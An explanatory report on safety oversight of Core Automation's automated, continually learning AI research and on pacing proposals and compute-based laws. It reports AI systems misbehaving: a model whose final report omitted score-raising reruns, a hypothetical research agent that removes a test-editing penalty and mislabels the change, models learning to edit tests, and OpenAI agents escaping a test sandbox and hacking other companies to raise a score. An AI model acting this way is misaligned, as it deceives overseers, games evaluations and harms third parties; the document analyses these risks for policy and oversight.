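A search in early December 2026 found no safety policy from Core Automation and no public statement from Tworek about how the company would test for dangerous abilities or when it would stop an experiment. The company may have no policy, or it may have a private one. Labs usually publish their safety tests when they release a model, and Core Automation hasn't released one.

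The closest thing to a safety statement is a line AGI House quotes from Tworek's talk, "There is no way to outsource your understanding". It suggests he wants people to keep understanding what the agents do, but a single sentence from a talk about doing research well isn't a safety commitment.

Whatever its policy turns out to be, Core Automation's plan makes two familiar safety problems harder: understanding how a new model came about, and knowing that the model people tested is the one customers are using.

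### Who understands the next model

One AutoResearch agent runs about 100 small experiments overnight, so twenty would run 2,000. If a person needed five minutes to read about each experiment, reading about all of them would take 167 hours, or the whole next workday for a team of twenty. In practice the team would read the agents' summaries, which can be misleading. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, one model's final report left out the reruns it had used to raise its score.

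In a hypothetical example, a lab trains a coding model by rewarding it when its code passes a set of tests and penalizing it for editing the tests. A research agent finds that the score rises by 2% without the penalty, so it removes the penalty and writes "simplified the reward" in its summary. The next model learns to edit the tests whenever it can't fix the code, and that model then does the research for the one after it. Anyone who read the changed line would probably have objected, but three models later, someone would have to search thousands of changes to find the cause.

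On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training.

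Understanding an automated lab's work is more manageable than 2,000 experiments a night suggests, because most experiments fail and only a few changes end up in the next model. A lab could require a person to read and explain each of those changes before a large training run, which might take a few days if 15 survived testing. That would slow the loop, though, and Core Automation is in a hurry. Sacra's *Core Automation's narrow timing risk* argues that the company must prove its new way of learning before larger labs build similar ideas into products they already sell.

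A small lab also has fewer people to spare for safety. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving over 100 more. Core Automation may not have that many employees.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

The dates and numbers below are invented, but they show what continual learning does to a safety test.

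| Date | Event | Harmful requests the model helps with, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Outside testers examine the model, and the company releases it | 2 |
| March 2 | The first nightly update changes the weights, using customers' work | Nobody tests it |
| April 20 | A security firm teaches the model to attack the firm's own systems, with permission | Nobody tests it |
| June 1 | The testers return | 40 |

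By June, 92 nightly updates have changed the model. The March report is still accurate, but it describes weights that nobody uses any more. The security firm did nothing wrong. The model learned to help with attacks but didn't learn that the firm's permission made them acceptable.

If the company saved a copy after each update, the testers could search for the harmful update by testing the middle copy, then the middle of whichever half contained the change, and so on. Seven tests would be enough for 92 updates, provided that a single update caused the harm and no later update reversed it. If the harm built up gradually, there would be no single update to undo.

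Ordinary training can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo further on Alpaca, a widely used set of harmless instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests the model complied with rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Newer models may hold up better, and the methods that reduce forgetting might protect refusals too. But a model that loses only 0.9 points on general tests, as in Subspace Tuning's best results, could still have lost some of its safeguards, because those tests measure other skills.

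A short automatic test every night would catch large changes but could miss smaller ones. Suppose it consists of 200 harmful requests. If the model now helps with 4% of them, the chance that it passes without a single failure is

0.96^200 ≈ 0.03%

If it helps with 1%, five times as many as in March, the chance is

0.99^200 ≈ 13%

A stricter alarm doesn't solve this, because even the original model, which helps with 0.2% of the requests, would fail at least one on about a third of nights. Giving each customer separate weights would make testing even harder, because a lab with 1,000 customers would have 1,000 models to test.

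A simpler remedy is for the company to collect a week of learning and test the resulting model before giving it to customers. The accountant would wait a week for the model to remember April, or use a note in the meantime. That delay seems acceptable for most office work, though it makes continual learning look a lot like releasing a new model every week.

### The debate about pacing

Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that in June 2026 Anthropic asked AI labs, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin to build their own successors. This process, called recursive self-improvement, is the feedback Core Automation hopes for, taken to the point where people are no longer needed.

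A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of the leading labs published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In it, they ask the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, some from staff at smaller labs such as Thinking Machines, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By August 2 it had 1,324, and Willison (2026) lists Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever among the signers. It is unclear whether anyone at Core Automation signed.

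The letter's signers ask for tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. This is less than the letter's title suggests, and people could sign it without wanting a slowdown now. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI said the world will need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

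In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that labs must slow down now so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He still opposes a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, he calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

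The November essay outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, limits on how fast capabilities may grow, and a waiting period. A lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period and delayed pretraining its next model from November to at least January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). During the 14 days, Anthropic may still use the new model for safety and security work.

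#### How much a wait would slow things down

A 60-day wait costs a lab much less than 60 days, because its researchers keep working with the previous model. A rough formula for the time lost is

delay = wait × (1 − old speed / new speed)

If the old model doubles the speed of research and the new one would raise it to 2.2 times the unaided speed, a 60-day wait delays research by about five days. If the new model would raise it to four times, the delay is 30 days. So the rule slows research most when a new model is a big improvement, which is presumably when people most want the extra time.

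*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in a detailed model of AI progress. A 60-day wait before using each new model delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days in total. A 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Amodei has said that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but these delays are much shorter. The exact figures depend on one model's assumptions, but the reason the delays are short does not.

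In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) objects that 14 days is hopelessly inadequate and that the dangerous race should stop altogether. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) is more sympathetic to the proposed law and agrees with Amodei that states should be free to go further than federal rules. But he considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate, so he doubts that persuading other labs to copy them would be enough.

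Continual learning would make a waiting period harder to apply. The period starts when a lab finishes training a new model, but Ceres, the model in Core Automation's January pitch, would never finish training. If it improved slightly every night, each version might differ too little from the last to trigger the rule. A regulator could compare the current weights with a copy saved three months earlier, but it would first have to write that comparison into the rule.

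#### Regulatory capture and small labs

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He was accusing established companies of asking for rules that would protect them from competitors. A $10 million annual safety programme would be a minor expense for OpenAI, but each year it would use up a tenth of Core Automation's first funding round. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) argues that the call for pacing may be sincere, but that a slower pace would also be strategically useful to the leading labs.

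The charge is only partly convincing as an objection to this plan. According to Parekh, the proposed rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so Core Automation would be exempt today. Anthropic's 14-day wait would not hurt Core Automation either, because it restricts only Anthropic. If anything, the wait slightly reduces the advantage that large labs get from using their best models before anyone else can rent them. The charge would be stronger if Core Automation found a much better way to train models. The company would then reach the frontier with little revenue, and would have to pay for assessments, testing and evaluators just as it became a serious competitor.

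There is a good case for having more labs. If three companies control the best research agents, they can decide who uses them and at what price. A small lab with a different method would give customers and governments another choice, and might discover something the large labs had no reason to look for.

But having more labs also makes it harder to slow down together. Axios describes the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each may prefer that everyone slow down but gains by carrying on while the others wait. If each lab independently has a 95% chance of keeping to an agreement, the chance that all of them do is 81% with four labs and 36% with 20. An exemption for small labs therefore makes sense only while they are well behind.

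The same difficulty arises between the US and China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that slowing American labs would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer advanced methods to steal. The size of this effect would depend on how much Chinese progress relies on American work.

### Which laws apply to Core Automation

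The most relevant laws on advanced AI are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. All three use training compute to identify the most capable models, and the two state laws also use revenue.

| Law | Training compute, in operations | Annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million for the strictest duties |
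| RAISE Act as amended, in force from January 2027 | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general models | More than 10^25 | No threshold |

Core Automation almost certainly falls below the revenue threshold. Sacra describes it as having no shipped product, and even the full $500 million from investors wouldn't count as revenue.

Core Automation has probably not used more than 10^26 operations to train a model either, because a run of that size would cost more than the company has reportedly raised. With another $500 million, it could afford one. Starting the run would make it a "frontier developer" under SB 53, whatever its revenue. It would have to publish a report when it released the model, protect whistleblowers, and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Only frontier developers above the revenue threshold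 must also publish a full plan for managing catastrophic risks.

The EU threshold is much easier to reach. At the rental price used earlier, a run of 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million. Above that threshold, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and its provider must test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The provider can try to persuade the European Commission that its model is an exception. Providers of smaller general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as technical documentation and a public summary of the training data. But these duties apply to models on the EU market, and Core Automation hasn't released a model.

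The AI Act generally exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and SB 53 requires only large developers to assess the risks of using a model internally. A lab with no revenue could therefore use a very capable model to do its research and have few obligations to regulators until it sold something. Amodei's plan would narrow this gap by requiring a risk assessment whenever a lab starts training a frontier model or using one internally, provided regulators recognized that the lab was near the frontier.

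Continual learning also fits these laws awkwardly. SB 53 requires a new report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, but a company could make 92 small updates, none of them substantial on its own. The rules on compute are clearer, because both SB 53 and the AI Act count training after the original run. Suppose a company releases a model in Europe on March 1 after 8 × 10^24 operations and spends another 10^22 on updates every day. The model would cross the EU threshold after 200 days, in mid-September, even if the company never released a new one.

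### If training needs far less data

The usual estimate of training compute is

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives 3.6 × 10^25 operations, above the EU threshold. If Core Automation achieved its reported goal and reached the same ability with 150 billion tokens, the figure would be 3.6 × 10^23. The model would be just as capable and dangerous but far below all three compute thresholds, and the training run would cost about $500,000 instead of $50 million.

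That would happen only if the new method saved compute as well as data. A developer who trained on the smaller text 100 times would use as much compute as before, and the law would still cover the model. Many data-saving methods tested so far work roughly like that.

Regulators could lower the threshold to 10^23 operations, but that would also cover many conventionally trained models that are much weaker. No single compute threshold works well for two methods whose efficiency differs a hundredfold. Ordinary progress already causes problems for the thresholds. By Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so SB 53 may not count some of the world's best models as frontier models.

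Under the AI Act, the Commission can adjust the threshold as algorithms improve. It can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, including its abilities and number of users. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

Amodei's plan would set limits by capability instead of compute, which makes more sense if the link between compute and ability is breaking down. But a developer can estimate compute before training begins, while testers can't measure abilities until there is a model to test. They would also have to test a model repeatedly if it keeps learning.
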